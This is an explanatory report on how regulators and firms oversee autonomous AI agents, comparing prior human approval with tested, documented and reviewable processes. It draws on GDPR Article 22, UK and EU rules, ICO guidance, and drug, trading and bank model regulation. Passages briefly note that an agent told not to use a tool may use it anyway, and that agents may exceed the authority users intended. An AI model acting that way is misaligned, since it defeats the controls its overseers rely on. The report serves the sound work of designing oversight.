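# Regulatory compliance for autonomous AI systems: human approval of each action, or documented and reviewable processes

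## What prior approval, records and later review each do

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions, such as sending a payment or changing a file, with little or no step-by-step direction from a person. Banks, insurers, software firms and government agencies have begun to use agents, including for work that regulators supervise. Supervision of that work has mostly been designed for human employees, where one person makes a decision, a senior person signs it, and an inspector can later ask either of them why. Greg Ruppert, an executive at FINRA, the body that oversees brokerage firms in the United States, warns in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* (2026) that agents may lack the transparency and predictability that this kind of supervision relies on.

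An organisation can keep control of an agent by requiring prior approval, meaning that a person signs off on an action before it takes effect. It can also use later review, examining all or a sample of the agent's actions after they take effect, which requires records of those actions. Much of the literature calls prior approval "human in the loop", though some writers use the phrase for almost any human involvement in a decision.

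### Agents, fixed programs and models that recommend

Older business software follows rules that a programmer wrote in advance. A simple claims program might pay any claim under $200 if the policy is active and covers the type of loss. Anyone who reads the rule can predict the result for any claim, and a tester can check every branch.

An agent receives a goal and decides what steps to take. To settle one insurance claim, it might read an email, examine a photograph, search the policy wording, ask for a missing receipt and then issue a payment. For the next claim, it might take different steps in a different order. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), says in its *Tech Futures* report on agentic AI (2026) that traditional software typically follows a fixed way of solving a problem, while an agent might generate several.

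Most of the agents that businesses are now adopting run on a large language model, a statistical model trained on vast amounts of text. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists what developers add to the model: instructions, a memory, and tools that let the agent act on other systems. The tools matter a great deal for control, since an agent that can only read a database cannot corrupt it. The framework therefore separates what an agent can do from how freely it decides what to do. It also notes that most business deployments mix fixed rules with some autonomy, so the difference between an agent and an ordinary program is one of degree.

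A model that only makes recommendations leaves it to a person to act on them. Bank of Singapore, a private bank, has a system that reads clients' tax filings, company reports and property documents and drafts a memo on where their wealth came from. According to IMDA, the system makes no credit or onboarding decisions, and designated staff validate the memo. If the draft is wrong, nothing happens to the client until a person relies on it. An agent acts on its own output, and requiring prior approval is one way to restore a human check before the action takes effect.

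How much human approval an agent needs is a design choice. In the strictest arrangement IMDA describes, a person approves every action. In less strict ones, the agent needs approval only at significant steps, or only at critical ones such as deleting a database. In the least strict, the agent completes the task without approval, and someone may audit its actions afterwards.

### An illustration: 10,000 claims a day

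Suppose an insurer uses an agent to settle small claims for spoiled food, cracked phone screens, delayed luggage and the like. The agent reads each claim, checks it against the policy, decides whether to pay and how much, and sends the money or a refusal. It handles 10,000 claims a day. The insurer and its figures are invented, and later sections use them again.

Suppose a person must approve each outcome and takes two minutes to do so. That adds up to 20,000 minutes, or about 333 staff hours, a day. The insurer would need about 42 full-time reviewers, each working eight hours without breaks.

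This estimate depends heavily on the assumption that each review takes two minutes. If reviewers spend thirty seconds on each claim, about ten people are enough. If they open the photographs, read the policy and sometimes ring the claimant, ten minutes is more realistic and the insurer needs over 200. A firm can always reduce the number of reviewers by having them check less thoroughly. With 42 reviewers, each sees around 240 claims a day, and if the agent gets one claim in a hundred wrong, each reviewer has to find two or three errors among them.

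Insurers already process some claims automatically and require human approval for others. According to Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* (2026), fully automated processing accounted for 49.7% of the company's German pet insurance claims in 2025, though automated processing need not involve an AI agent. Allianz does use agents for food-spoilage claims in Australia, and total processing time for those under 500 Australian dollars fell from around seven days to less than one. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* (2025) describes a system called Project Nemo, in which seven specialised agents work through simple claims and a person makes the final payout decision. Prior approval of small claims is evidently compatible with a large gain in speed, but Allianz's description gives no figure for how often the person changes the outcome.

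### Before, during and after an action

Control before an action includes both controls on the system as a whole and approval of individual actions. For the system as a whole, an organisation decides which tools and data the agent may use. It also carries out validation, which is documented testing, before use and at intervals afterwards, of whether a process or model does what it is meant to do. For agents, IMDA recommends testing whether the system completes the task, follows the organisation's procedures and calls the right tools with the right inputs. Prior approval happens once per action, so a manager who signs off the launch of the claims agent has not yet approved any refusal it later sends.

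In some intermediate arrangements, a person approves the limits within which an agent may act. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, runs its monthly payroll through an agent. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that specifies which employee records the agent may use and caps both expense claims and the total bank transfer.

While the agent is working, most of the control has to come from software, because the agent acts too fast for a person to follow. An automated control is a check that software carries out without a person, such as blocking a payment above a limit. At Terminal 3 the hardware blocks any action outside the credential and logs the attempt. Other controls of this kind cap how often an agent may use a tool, or halt it after repeated failures until somebody has looked. IMDA prefers hard limits to written instructions, for a good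 reason: an agent with orders not to use a tool may use it anyway, while an agent without access to the tool cannot. (A blocked payment never takes effect, so one could just as well file the block under "before". What sets it apart from prior approval is that no person looks at the payment.)

Records, review and correction come after the action. The basic record is the audit trail, which lists in time order what a system received, did and was permitted to do. Reviewers use it to find mistakes, and the organisation then corrects the individual cases and, if necessary, the agent. Corrections to the agent fall under change control, the rule that no change to a system goes live until somebody has recorded, tested and authorised it. Without that rule, a past review may not describe the system now in use.

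Organisations often combine these controls. Dayos, a software company whose agent handles its internal IT requests, sorts the requests by severity, reversibility and the feasibility of human oversight. For password resets and similar requests, about 60% of the total, the agent acts without an engineer's approval, and a reviewer audits a cross-section biweekly. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the fault and an engineer must approve the fix. The agent may not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

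### The jobs that approval does

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a study of how law deals with people inside automated systems, criticizes policymakers for rarely explaining why a person should approve an action. It lists nine possible roles for that person. Four jobs drawn from the list matter most here: catching errors, applying judgment to unusual cases, giving the affected person a human decision-maker, and establishing who is responsible. These jobs make different demands on the approver. Correcting errors requires the power to change the result, while explaining a decision, another possible role, requires only insight into it.

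Correcting errors is the most familiar of these jobs. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to detect benefit fraud. Without human involvement, it flagged people, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them did not monitor, and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds if they did not answer. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found 93% of these fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44% in cases that a person had reviewed. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap is not a clean measure of what the reviewers added. It still points in favour of human review, although the 44% error rate shows that reviewers can miss many mistakes.

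In the same case, later review found the errors, and Michigan reversed about 44,000 cases and refunded $21 million, according to the press report that Crootof and colleagues cite. But the state had already taken the money. Later review can replace approval as a remedy for error only to the extent that the organisation can undo the action and the person affected can bear the wait. However, a reviewer with a month of records can see patterns that an approver looking at one claim cannot, such as an agent refusing every claim with a handwritten receipt. Much depends on how the reviewer picks cases, because the insurer will hear from customers whom the agent wrongly refused but not from those it overpaid.

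Unusual cases may require an exception even when the system has applied its rule correctly, because the rule may not fit them. Crootof and colleagues give the example of software that estimates a medical treatment's risk by assuming that blood transfusions are available. The estimate is useless for a patient who refuses transfusions on religious grounds, and a doctor who knows the patient will set it aside. Keeping records does not by itself allow for such exceptions. A later reviewer can make one only if the case reaches them and the record includes the fact that made it unusual. However, an approver who tailors every decision gives up the fairness of treating like cases alike, which is one reason to automate.

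The third job is to protect the dignity of the person affected. Some argue that letting a machine make an important decision about a person treats that person as an object, and this concern lies behind European data protection law's limits on automated decisions. Crootof and colleagues distinguish two forms of the argument. In the strong form, human involvement matters in itself, so no log or audit could replace it. In the weaker form, it matters because of what the human does, such as listening to the person's side and reconsidering the decision. A later review could do that if the affected person can ask for one and the reviewer can change the outcome. Reviewing a sample of files without hearing from the people affected does not protect dignity under either form.

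A signature identifies the person to ask about a decision, and it seems fair to hold that person responsible if they had the power, information, judgment and time to decide otherwise. Often they lacked at least one of these. Crootof and colleagues borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they could not really control. In one of their examples, the destroyer USS John McCain collided with another ship in 2017 after a confusing navigation display left the crew unaware of which station was steering. Ten sailors died. The Navy charged the captain with homicide and later installed a modified version of the same navigation system across its destroyers.

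Records look like a serious alternative here. They can show who set the agent's limits, who tested it and who authorised the last change, and these people often had more influence over the outcome than whoever clicked "approve". An organisation also keeps its own responsibility when it leaves out the approver. The ICO states that organisations remain responsible for the data protection compliance of the agents they deploy. But records only supply evidence, and somebody still has to read them and hold a person or a firm to account.

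Approval has other uses, some less admirable. It slows the system down, which helps when speed causes the harm, though a cap on payments per hour might work as well. It also protects jobs, and it can serve as proof that someone acted on the risk, even if the approver achieves nothing. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop currently serve this last purpose.

### Documentation, consistency and reviewability

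Documentation is the written account of a process: what the system is for, what it may do, how the organisation tested it, who authorised it and what has changed since. It describes how the process should handle claims in general. A reviewer needs the audit trail to find out what happened to a particular claim.

Consistency means treating like cases alike, across repeated runs and over time. A consistent agent can still be wrong, for example if it wrongly refuses every late claim. In 2023 Crootof and colleagues listed consistency among the strengths of algorithms, reasoning that a finished model should give the same output for the same input. Agents built on language models do not automatically have this strength. IMDA calls their behaviour inherently stochastic, meaning partly random, and advises organisations to run the same test several times to see whether the results change.

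A process is reviewable if its records let an outsider reconstruct a decision and judge whether it met the rules. A large quantity of logs is not enough. If the insurer stores the amount of every payment but not the policy wording that the agent consulted, it has 10,000 entries a day and no way to tell whether any payment was correct. The records should also show what people did, including who chose the limits and who handled the complaint. Even with a full log, it may take time to find out why an agent acted as it did. The ICO expects that this may require an intensive investigation of logs and error conditions.

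There are four competing views on how much to rely on human approval and how much on process. The first is that a person should approve each significant decision. The second is that a tested, documented and monitored process can serve the same purpose as approval, often better. The third is that the amount of approval should depend on the action's risk and the agent's track record. The fourth is that approval and documentation are both inadequate, even together. The disagreement is partly about values, above all whether people are owed a human decision-maker. Much of the rest is about facts: whether approvers catch bad actions, whether records can show what an agent did and why, how auditors test automated systems and whether their methods suit agents, and whether agents behave consistently enough to be judged from a sample.

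## The case for a person approving each significant decision

The case for prior approval concerns significant decisions, such as refusing a loan, stopping a benefit or closing the account through which someone earns a living. Hardly anyone wants a person to approve each search an agent runs while settling a claim. Supporters argue that a person can notice what the rules did not foresee, can answer questions about the decision, and owes the affected individual some thought before making it. Prior approval can also prevent harms that a later review could not undo.

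### What a person adds

Suppose the insurer with 10,000 claims a day requires customers to report a loss within 30 days. A customer reports a freezer full of spoiled food after 45 days because she had been in hospital for six weeks. Refusing her claim would be correct under the rule, but a person who reads her email may decide that the deadline should not apply to her, even if the rule's author never considered hospital stays. This argument was stronger against older software, which could not have understood the email. An agent built on a language model may well spot the problem, but it may lack permission to waive the deadline, and an insurer could sensibly hesitate to give that permission to a system that handles so many claims.

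A customer, manager or judge can ask a person who refuses a claim to explain why. Knowing this gives that person a reason to read the file properly. They can also ask an AI agent, but its answer may not describe what actually produced the refusal, and the agent has no job or licence to lose if the answer is poor.

Prior approval also puts the burden of finding errors on the organisation, which has the file and the staff. With later review, the affected person often has to discover the decision, understand it, complain and wait. People who are ill, poor or unfamiliar with the language are the least likely to manage this. Even an approver who is no wiser than the agent can catch some errors that would otherwise remain until somebody complained.

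Regulators can take years to penalize a company for automated decisions. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings. Drivers could not earn money through the platform while their accounts were blocked. France's data protection regulator, CNIL, received a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers in 2020, according to its *Automated decisions* (2026). The Dutch regulator, which handled the case because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands, announced a fine of €824,990,000 in August 2026. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) quotes the regulator's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, who said the decisions "should first have been reviewed by a human".

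Uber disputes part of this. In a news report carried by Euronext, the company said that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling, according to the European Data Protection Board's notice *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. A company can also review its own decisions much faster than a regulator can, so later review does not normally take six years. These drivers waited that long after Uber, as the regulator found, had provided too little human review.

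This argument assumes that approvers examine what they approve, an empirical question covered in a later section. It also depends on a definition of "significant", which lawmakers have tried to provide.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

European law has contained a version of this argument for almost fifty years. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces it to a 1978 French law that barred courts from basing a decision that assessed someone's behaviour solely on automated processing. A 1995 EU directive extended the idea beyond the courts. Its successor, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since May 2018 and gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way.

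The rule therefore applies only if there is a decision about a person. The GDPR does not define "decision", but its preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without any human intervention. An agent that refuses a customer's claim is making a decision about that customer. An agent that deletes a database or pays a supplier's invoice usually is not making a decision about any individual, even if a mistake would be expensive, so Article 22 does not cover many of an agent's actions.

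The decision must also be solely automated. In 2017 guidelines, the EU's data protection authorities said that a token review by a person does not count as human involvement. If a reviewer accepts every score the software produces, the decision is still solely automated.

Finally, the effect must be significant. A legal effect is a change in someone's rights or contractual status, such as the cancellation of a contract or the refusal of a social benefit. The phrase "similarly significant" is vaguer. Refusing a claim for $60 of spoiled food arguably has a legal effect, because it settles whether the insurer will pay a debt under the contract, though one could argue that the rule was never meant for such small sums. In a case that reached the EU's Court of Justice in 2025 (C-203/22), a phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month based on an automated credit assessment.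 The court held that such a customer is entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that a company cannot refuse to answer simply by citing trade secrecy.

If all these conditions are met, the company must either involve a person meaningfully or rely on one of the three exceptions in Article 22. These apply when the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract, when EU or national law authorises it, or when the person it affects has explicitly consented.

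The insurer would probably rely on its contract with the customer, but it would have to show that automation is "necessary" and not just cheaper, since it could hire 42 reviewers. Under the 2017 guidelines, necessity depends on whether a less intrusive method would work, but the guidelines also allow for cases where the quantity of data makes routine human involvement impractical. At 10,000 claims a day, the insurer has a decent argument, but it might not succeed.

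A company that relies on contract or consent must offer safeguards that at least let the affected person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. If the company relies on a law instead, that law must contain suitable safeguards. A company may use health, ethnicity and other specially protected data in such decisions only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest. The operator of an agent that reads free text could easily break this rule unintentionally. For example, a customer whose luggage is late might claim for replacement insulin, and the claim would then contain health data.

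Article 22 thus requires a person to take part in the decision unless an exception applies. The exceptions greatly weaken the article's support for prior approval, because under them it may be enough for a person to be available after the decision.

### Credit scores and the SCHUFA ruling

In December 2023, the Court of Justice made it much harder for companies to avoid Article 22 by having one firm's software produce a score and another firm's employee make the decision. The case concerned SCHUFA, a large German credit bureau.

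A woman who had been refused a loan asked the credit bureau SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. The bureau told her the score and explained the method in general terms, but withheld the weights as a trade secret and argued that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

 

The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led the bank to refuse a loan. The judges were also concerned that the customer would otherwise be left unprotected, because the bureau would say it had decided nothing and the bank would not know how the score was calculated. They treated Article 22 as a prohibition, which a company can breach even if nobody objects.

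The ruling matters for agents that only make recommendations. Suppose the insurer's agent scores each claim for suspected fraud, and staff refuse nearly every claim that scores above 90. The score may then legally count as the decision, even though staff sign each refusal. The court set no percentage for how often staff must depart from a score before they are no longer drawing on it strongly, so a firm whose staff overrule the agent one time in five can't be sure whether its scores count as decisions.

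### The EU's pending changes

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the new text would move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The proposal would also let a company rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision, which would remove most of the insurer's doubt about the word "necessary".

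These changes have not passed, so the 2016 wording still applies. An early compromise among the member states appeared to drop the restructuring of Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* describes its provisions on personal data, AI training, cookies and incident reporting, and mentions no change to Article 22. Negotiations on a final text cannot begin until the European Parliament also has a position, which is due in February according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026).

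### The United Kingdom's new default

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but on 5 February 2026 it replaced Article 22 of its version with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The new articles do not apply to earlier decisions.

Under the new text in the UK GDPR's *Chapter III Rights of the data subject*, a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in making it. A company may make significant decisions this way if it informs people about the decisions and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. None of these measures has to come before the decision takes effect.

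The old prohibition still applies to specially protected data. A company that uses such data needs either explicit consent or a substantial public interest. If it relies on public interest, a contract must also make the decision necessary, or a law must require or authorise it. The insulin claim would therefore be a problem in Britain as well. With Parliament's approval, ministers can also make regulations defining what counts as meaningful human involvement, so the test could change without a new Act.

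The British insurer could let its agent settle ordinary claims without first finding an exception. A person would review a decision only if the customer asked. Suppose the agent wrongly refuses 50 claims a day and one in ten of those customers asks for a review. A person then looks at five of the wrongful refusals, and the other 45 stand unless the insurer finds them another way.

### What counts as meaningful involvement

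In both legal systems, much therefore depends on whether the human involvement is meaningful. The ICO published draft guidance on this on 31 March 2026, along with a report on automated recruitment. The report draws on work with more than 30 employers. Most of them believed their software only supported decisions made by people, but the ICO found that the software was often making the decisions.

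The ICO's chapter *Meaningful human involvement* describes a recruitment tool that rates candidates red, amber or green. The hiring manager is trained to review every score, but concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated. The decision about a green candidate in the same round may have had meaningful human involvement, since the manager weighed up the answers. Whether approval is genuine therefore depends on how each decision was made, and a company cannot establish it by pointing to its procedure.

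Under the ICO's central test, a person must be able to change the outcome before it takes effect, with the competence to judge it and permission to depart from the software's recommendation. The reviewer should also be trained to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks, according to the law firm Covington's summary of the draft on the blog Inside Privacy. People who designed or configured the system do not count, because they finished their work before anyone applied for the job. Good design may improve a decision, but the ICO would still treat the decision as automated, which weakens the case for replacing prior approval with careful design.

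In the draft, the ICO does not count a result as a relevant decision if software merely applies a rule that a person has already set, such as accepting or declining payment cards by type. A fixed program that pays any valid claim under $200 might therefore be exempt, but an agent that interprets a photograph to reach the same result would not be. The ICO also recognises that the same decision, such as freezing a bank account, can be significant for one person and trivial for another. It encourages organisations to apply the safeguards to everyone unless they can reliably tell who would be significantly affected.

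Consultation on the draft guidance closed on 29 May 2026, and the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising dated 13 November, refers to the final version as forthcoming. The ICO has also asked for evidence about AI agents by 20 November. Rijo's *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (2026) lists logging and agent security among the themes. The ICO will use the answers to help develop a statutory code on AI and automated decisions.

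### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act deals with human oversight of systems the Act classes as high-risk. These include systems used for hiring, credit scoring, access to public benefits, and pricing life and health insurance. AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, can also be high-risk. The Act does not list agents that settle claims for spoiled food as high-risk.

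Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for anomalies and interpret its output correctly. The design should also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checks. They must be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to stop the system safely. The organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Separate duties cover the system's logs.

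None of this amounts to prior approval. A bank could in principle satisfy Article 14 while its software refused a thousand loan applications that no employee had read, provided that trained staff were monitoring the system and could reverse any refusal or shut the system down. The bank would still have to comply with Article 22 of the GDPR, which would be harder. The power to stop a system is valuable when something goes wrong on a large scale, but it does little for one applicant whose refusal looks like all the others.

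Article 14 does require approval in one situation, remote biometric identification. This means recognising people at a distance, for example by matching faces on a camera feed against a database. A user of such a system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive the requirement for separate verification in policing, migration, border control and asylum where lawmakers consider it disproportionate, although a false match in these areas could do a lot of damage. Still, the provision shows that the Act's drafters were able to require approval of each output and chose not to do so for high-risk systems generally.

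These duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to Digital Policy Alert. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that a system in the first group that is on the market before its date must meet the requirements only if somebody substantially modifies it afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. An older hiring tool in a private company could therefore remain outside Article 14 for years.

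### Medical denials and brokerage in the United States

California has gone further than Article 14 in one area. Under its Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, AI or other software that health plans and insurers use to assess medical necessity may not deny, delay or modify care on those grounds. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may decide whether treatment is medically necessary, and they must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances.

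An agent could still collect the records, point out what is missing, and perhaps draft a recommendation. But the statute requires the professional to make the decision, not just approve one that software has already made. It sets no minimum time for the review, so a hurried professional could reduce the review to a formality.

The reasons for prior approval are unusually strong here. Patients differ in ways that a general rule may miss, a delay can do permanent harm, and a physician can lose their licence over a bad decision. Even so, the California law that requires a physician's approval also requires insurers to review the software's performance periodically and to keep the software open to inspection by regulators.

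American brokerage regulation is much less specific. According to Ruppert's summary, FINRA's 2026 oversight report warns that agents may act "without human validation and approval" or exceed the authority their users intended, and that complicated chains of reasoning may be hard to audit. The concern is practical because the brokerage industry is beginning to explore agents that execute trades with varying levels of human oversight.

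But FINRA does not prohibit the practices it lists as risks. Ruppert states that the observations create no new requirements and that FINRA's existing rules, which are meant to be technology-neutral, still apply. A brokerage firm does not break a rule just because its agent acts without approval. The firm would have to show that it supervises the activity adequately, and prior approval is one way to do that.

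### Which rules require approval

Of these provisions, only California's rule on medical necessity and the AI Act's two-person check on biometric matches flatly require a person to act before the outcome takes effect, and the biometric check has exceptions. Article 22 of the GDPR requires meaningful human involvement by default in significant decisions about individuals. Where a company can rely on a contract or explicit consent, the article requires only that people can obtain human intervention and contest the decision. The UK has made this later review the general rule and keeps the stricter requirement mainly for specially protected data. The rest of the AI Act's Article 14 requires that people be able to intervene, not that they do so, and FINRA's list imposes no duty to approve decisions.

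The insurer could therefore probably settle most of its 10,000 daily claims without prior approval, with some legal risk in the EU and less in the UK. In both places it would need staff authorized to reconsider a refusal when a customer asked. It could not refuse surgery in California this way. If its agent deleted the company's own records or paid the wrong supplier, none of these rules would ordinarily have required anyone to approve the action first.

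## The case for relying on a tested, documented and monitored process

Drug makers, trading firms and banks have long run processes that are too fast, or produce too many results, for a person to approve each result. Their regulators ask for evidence that the process works and for limits that stop it when it goes wrong, rather than a signature on every syringe, share order or credit score. Supporters of this approach think regulators should treat AI agents the same way.

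Supporters of this process argue that it would cost less and reveal more about the agent's errors. Instead of paying 42 people to approve every claim, the insurer could test the agent on several thousand past claims before launch, cap its payments in software, and have four or five people spend ten minutes on each of 200 claims picked at random every day. These reviewers would find out how often the agent is wrong and in which kinds of claim. The 42 approvers might never learn this, because an approver who misses an error leaves no record of it. However, the insurer would lose the chance to stop most bad refusals before they reach the customer.

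### Manufacturing: validating what nobody can inspect

A manufacturer cannot test whether a sealed syringe is sterile without opening it, which makes it unusable. Testing a sample does not help much if contamination is rare. If one syringe in a thousand is contaminated, testing 20 syringes will miss the problem about 98% of the time.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) dealt with this problem for medical devices in a 1996 regulation, 21 CFR 820.75, which required manufacturers to validate any process whose results they could not fully verify by later inspection and test. Since 2 February 2026, the FDA's rules have instead incorporated ISO 13485, the international standard for quality management at device makers. Clause 7.5.6 of the standard keeps this requirement and extends it to output that the manufacturer could verify but does not. By that logic, an insurer that could check every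 claim but chooses not to would have to show that its process works.

To validate a steam steriliser, engineers check the equipment and measure temperatures throughout a full chamber, since the coldest spot determines whether the whole load is safe. They also add test strips that each carry a million heat-resistant bacterial spores. In one common method, a cycle of half the normal length has to kill all of them. If half a cycle cuts the number of spores by a factor of a million, the second half should do the same again. An item that started with a million spores then has roughly a one-in-a-million chance of still carrying a live one, a rate too low for any manufacturer to establish by testing finished syringes.

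The manufacturer sets the pass marks in advance and documents the method, the results and the approval of the validation. In routine production, instruments record the temperature, pressure and time for every load. If a load falls outside the validated range, the manufacturer must hold it back and decide what to do with it. A change to the process requires the manufacturer to review it again and possibly revalidate it. The standard also requires manufacturers to validate production software before first use and, where appropriate, after changes.

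The FDA similarly advises drug makers, in its guidance *Process Validation* (2011), to keep collecting data about a process for as long as they sell the product. With the FDA's permission, makers of some drugs sterilised in their final containers may skip the sterility test on the finished batch and rely on the steriliser's records instead. This practice, called parametric release, is about as close as any industry comes to replacing inspection with records.

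A tested and documented process can still include human approval. American drug rules require the manufacturer's quality control unit to review each batch's production records before releasing it, so one decision covers thousands of vials. An insurer could similarly hold each day's decisions until the evening and release them together after someone checks the totals, the refusal rate and any unusual cases. Customers would wait a few extra hours, but the insurer could stop a day's faulty decisions before they took effect. This check would not catch a single wrong refusal on an otherwise normal day.

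### Algorithmic trading: limits, tests and a way to stop

Trading algorithms can send thousands of orders a second, so requiring a person to approve each one first would end the business. Regulators have instead focused on what the software can do.

In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted Rule 15c3-5 in 2010, after some brokers had let customers send orders straight to exchanges without any checks. A broker's systems must now reject orders that would exceed pre-set credit or capital limits, have a price or size that looks wrong, or appear to be duplicates. Surveillance staff must receive reports of completed trades immediately. The broker has to document these controls and, with narrow exceptions, keep them under its direct control so that customers cannot raise the limits. It must review the controls' effectiveness at least once a year, and its chief executive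 must certify annually that they comply with the rule.

RTS 6, a set of European Union technical standards that has applied to trading firms since January 2018, requires them to test an algorithm before use and to have a kill switch, a control that halts a system at once. The American rule does not expressly require brokers to do either. Under RTS 6, the firm must run its tests in an environment separate from the live market, and a person designated by senior management must authorise the algorithm's launch. The firm must initially restrict the algorithm, for instance by limiting the number of instruments it trades and the value of its orders.

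Once the algorithm is live, automated controls block orders outside set ranges of price, value and volume. Another control switches the algorithm off after it has repeated a strategy a set number of times, until a designated member of staff turns it back on. Monitoring systems must raise alerts within five seconds of the event. In an emergency, the firm must be able to cancel all its outstanding orders at once. Every year the firm assesses and validates its systems, including a stress test with twice the highest number of messages from the previous six months. The risk management function writes a validation report, which internal audit checks and senior management approves.

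RTS 6 also requires prior approval when a control blocks an order that the firm still wants to send. The risk management function must verify the order, and a designated person must authorise it. Approvers therefore see a few unusual orders a day and can think about each one, which seems a better use of their time than confirming thousands of ordinary ones.

The insurer could adopt much of this by capping each payment and the total paid per hour, and by halting the agent if its refusal rate leaves the normal range. But these limits mainly protect the firm from large or fast losses. Wrongly refusing a $60 claim costs the insurer nothing and would not trigger any of them. Limits don't always protect the firm either, since Rule 15c3-5 was already in force when Knight Capital suffered its losses in 2012.

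### Bank models: from SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

Bank models are the most similar to the insurer's agent, because banks use some of them to make decisions about people. A bank can use a credit model to refuse a loan without any employee reading the application. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on such models. Bankers usually call it SR 11-7, after the Federal Reserve's number for it.

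The regulators expected a bank to keep an inventory of its models, including each one's purpose and weaknesses. Before a model went into use, people who had not built it were to examine its theory, data and assumptions. Once it was in use, the bank was to compare the model's predictions with what happened. If a model predicted that 2% of a group of borrowers would default and 5% did, the bank had to find out why, and then adjust the model, restrict its use or drop it. The documentation was supposed to let someone unfamiliar with the model understand how it worked. The regulators also wanted "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with enough expertise, independence and standing to force a change, but they did not ask anyone to approve individual loans.

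A bank can carry out these steps badly. In January 2012, reviewers at JPMorgan approved a new model to measure the risk of a large portfolio of credit derivatives. According to the bank's task force report (2013), the model ran on spreadsheets into which staff copied data by hand. One formula divided by a sum instead of an average, which made the portfolio look safer than it was, and the bank missed the error during both validation and approval. The portfolio lost about $6 billion that year, though the formula was only one of many causes.

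On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced SR 11-7. The OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) issued the same text. It keeps validation, monitoring, inventories and effective challenge, but in a softer form. The agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and examiners will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They may still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. A bank with an urgent need may start using a model before validation is complete, but the agencies then suggest closer monitoring or limits on its use.

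A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because the agencies consider such models "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies expect banks to determine suitable controls through their general risk management. Michelle Bowman, who leads bank supervision at the Federal Reserve, said the same in May 2026.

Nobody can therefore cite SR 26-2 as permission to run an agent without prior approval. The agencies did not say that validation fails for agents, or that a person must approve agents' actions. But the reason they gave is a problem for the process view, because a validation report loses its value when the system it describes keeps changing.

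The OCC wrote in *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the new guidance, that the three agencies would "in the near future" issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents. An OCC report repeats the plan, according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*. The request does not appear to have come out by early December 2026.

Examiners were already asking about AI during routine bank examinations by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. On 4 November the OCC gave them a framework for these questions in *Super Intelligence* (2026). Following an executive order, the OCC now uses "super intelligence" for what most people call AI.

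The framework has sixteen components. One covers human approval and monitoring, and others cover permitted use, testing, documentation, performance monitoring and internal audit. According to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), some principles of model risk management may be useful for agents, but banks may need to adapt them to systems whose output varies or that suppliers update continuously. The framework creates no new requirements for banks, so it fills the gap in SR 26-2 with questions for examiners to ask rather than a standard that banks could meet. The OCC (2026) states that AI helped to prepare the document and that a human "reviewed, edited, and approved" the content.

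### Reviewable decisions

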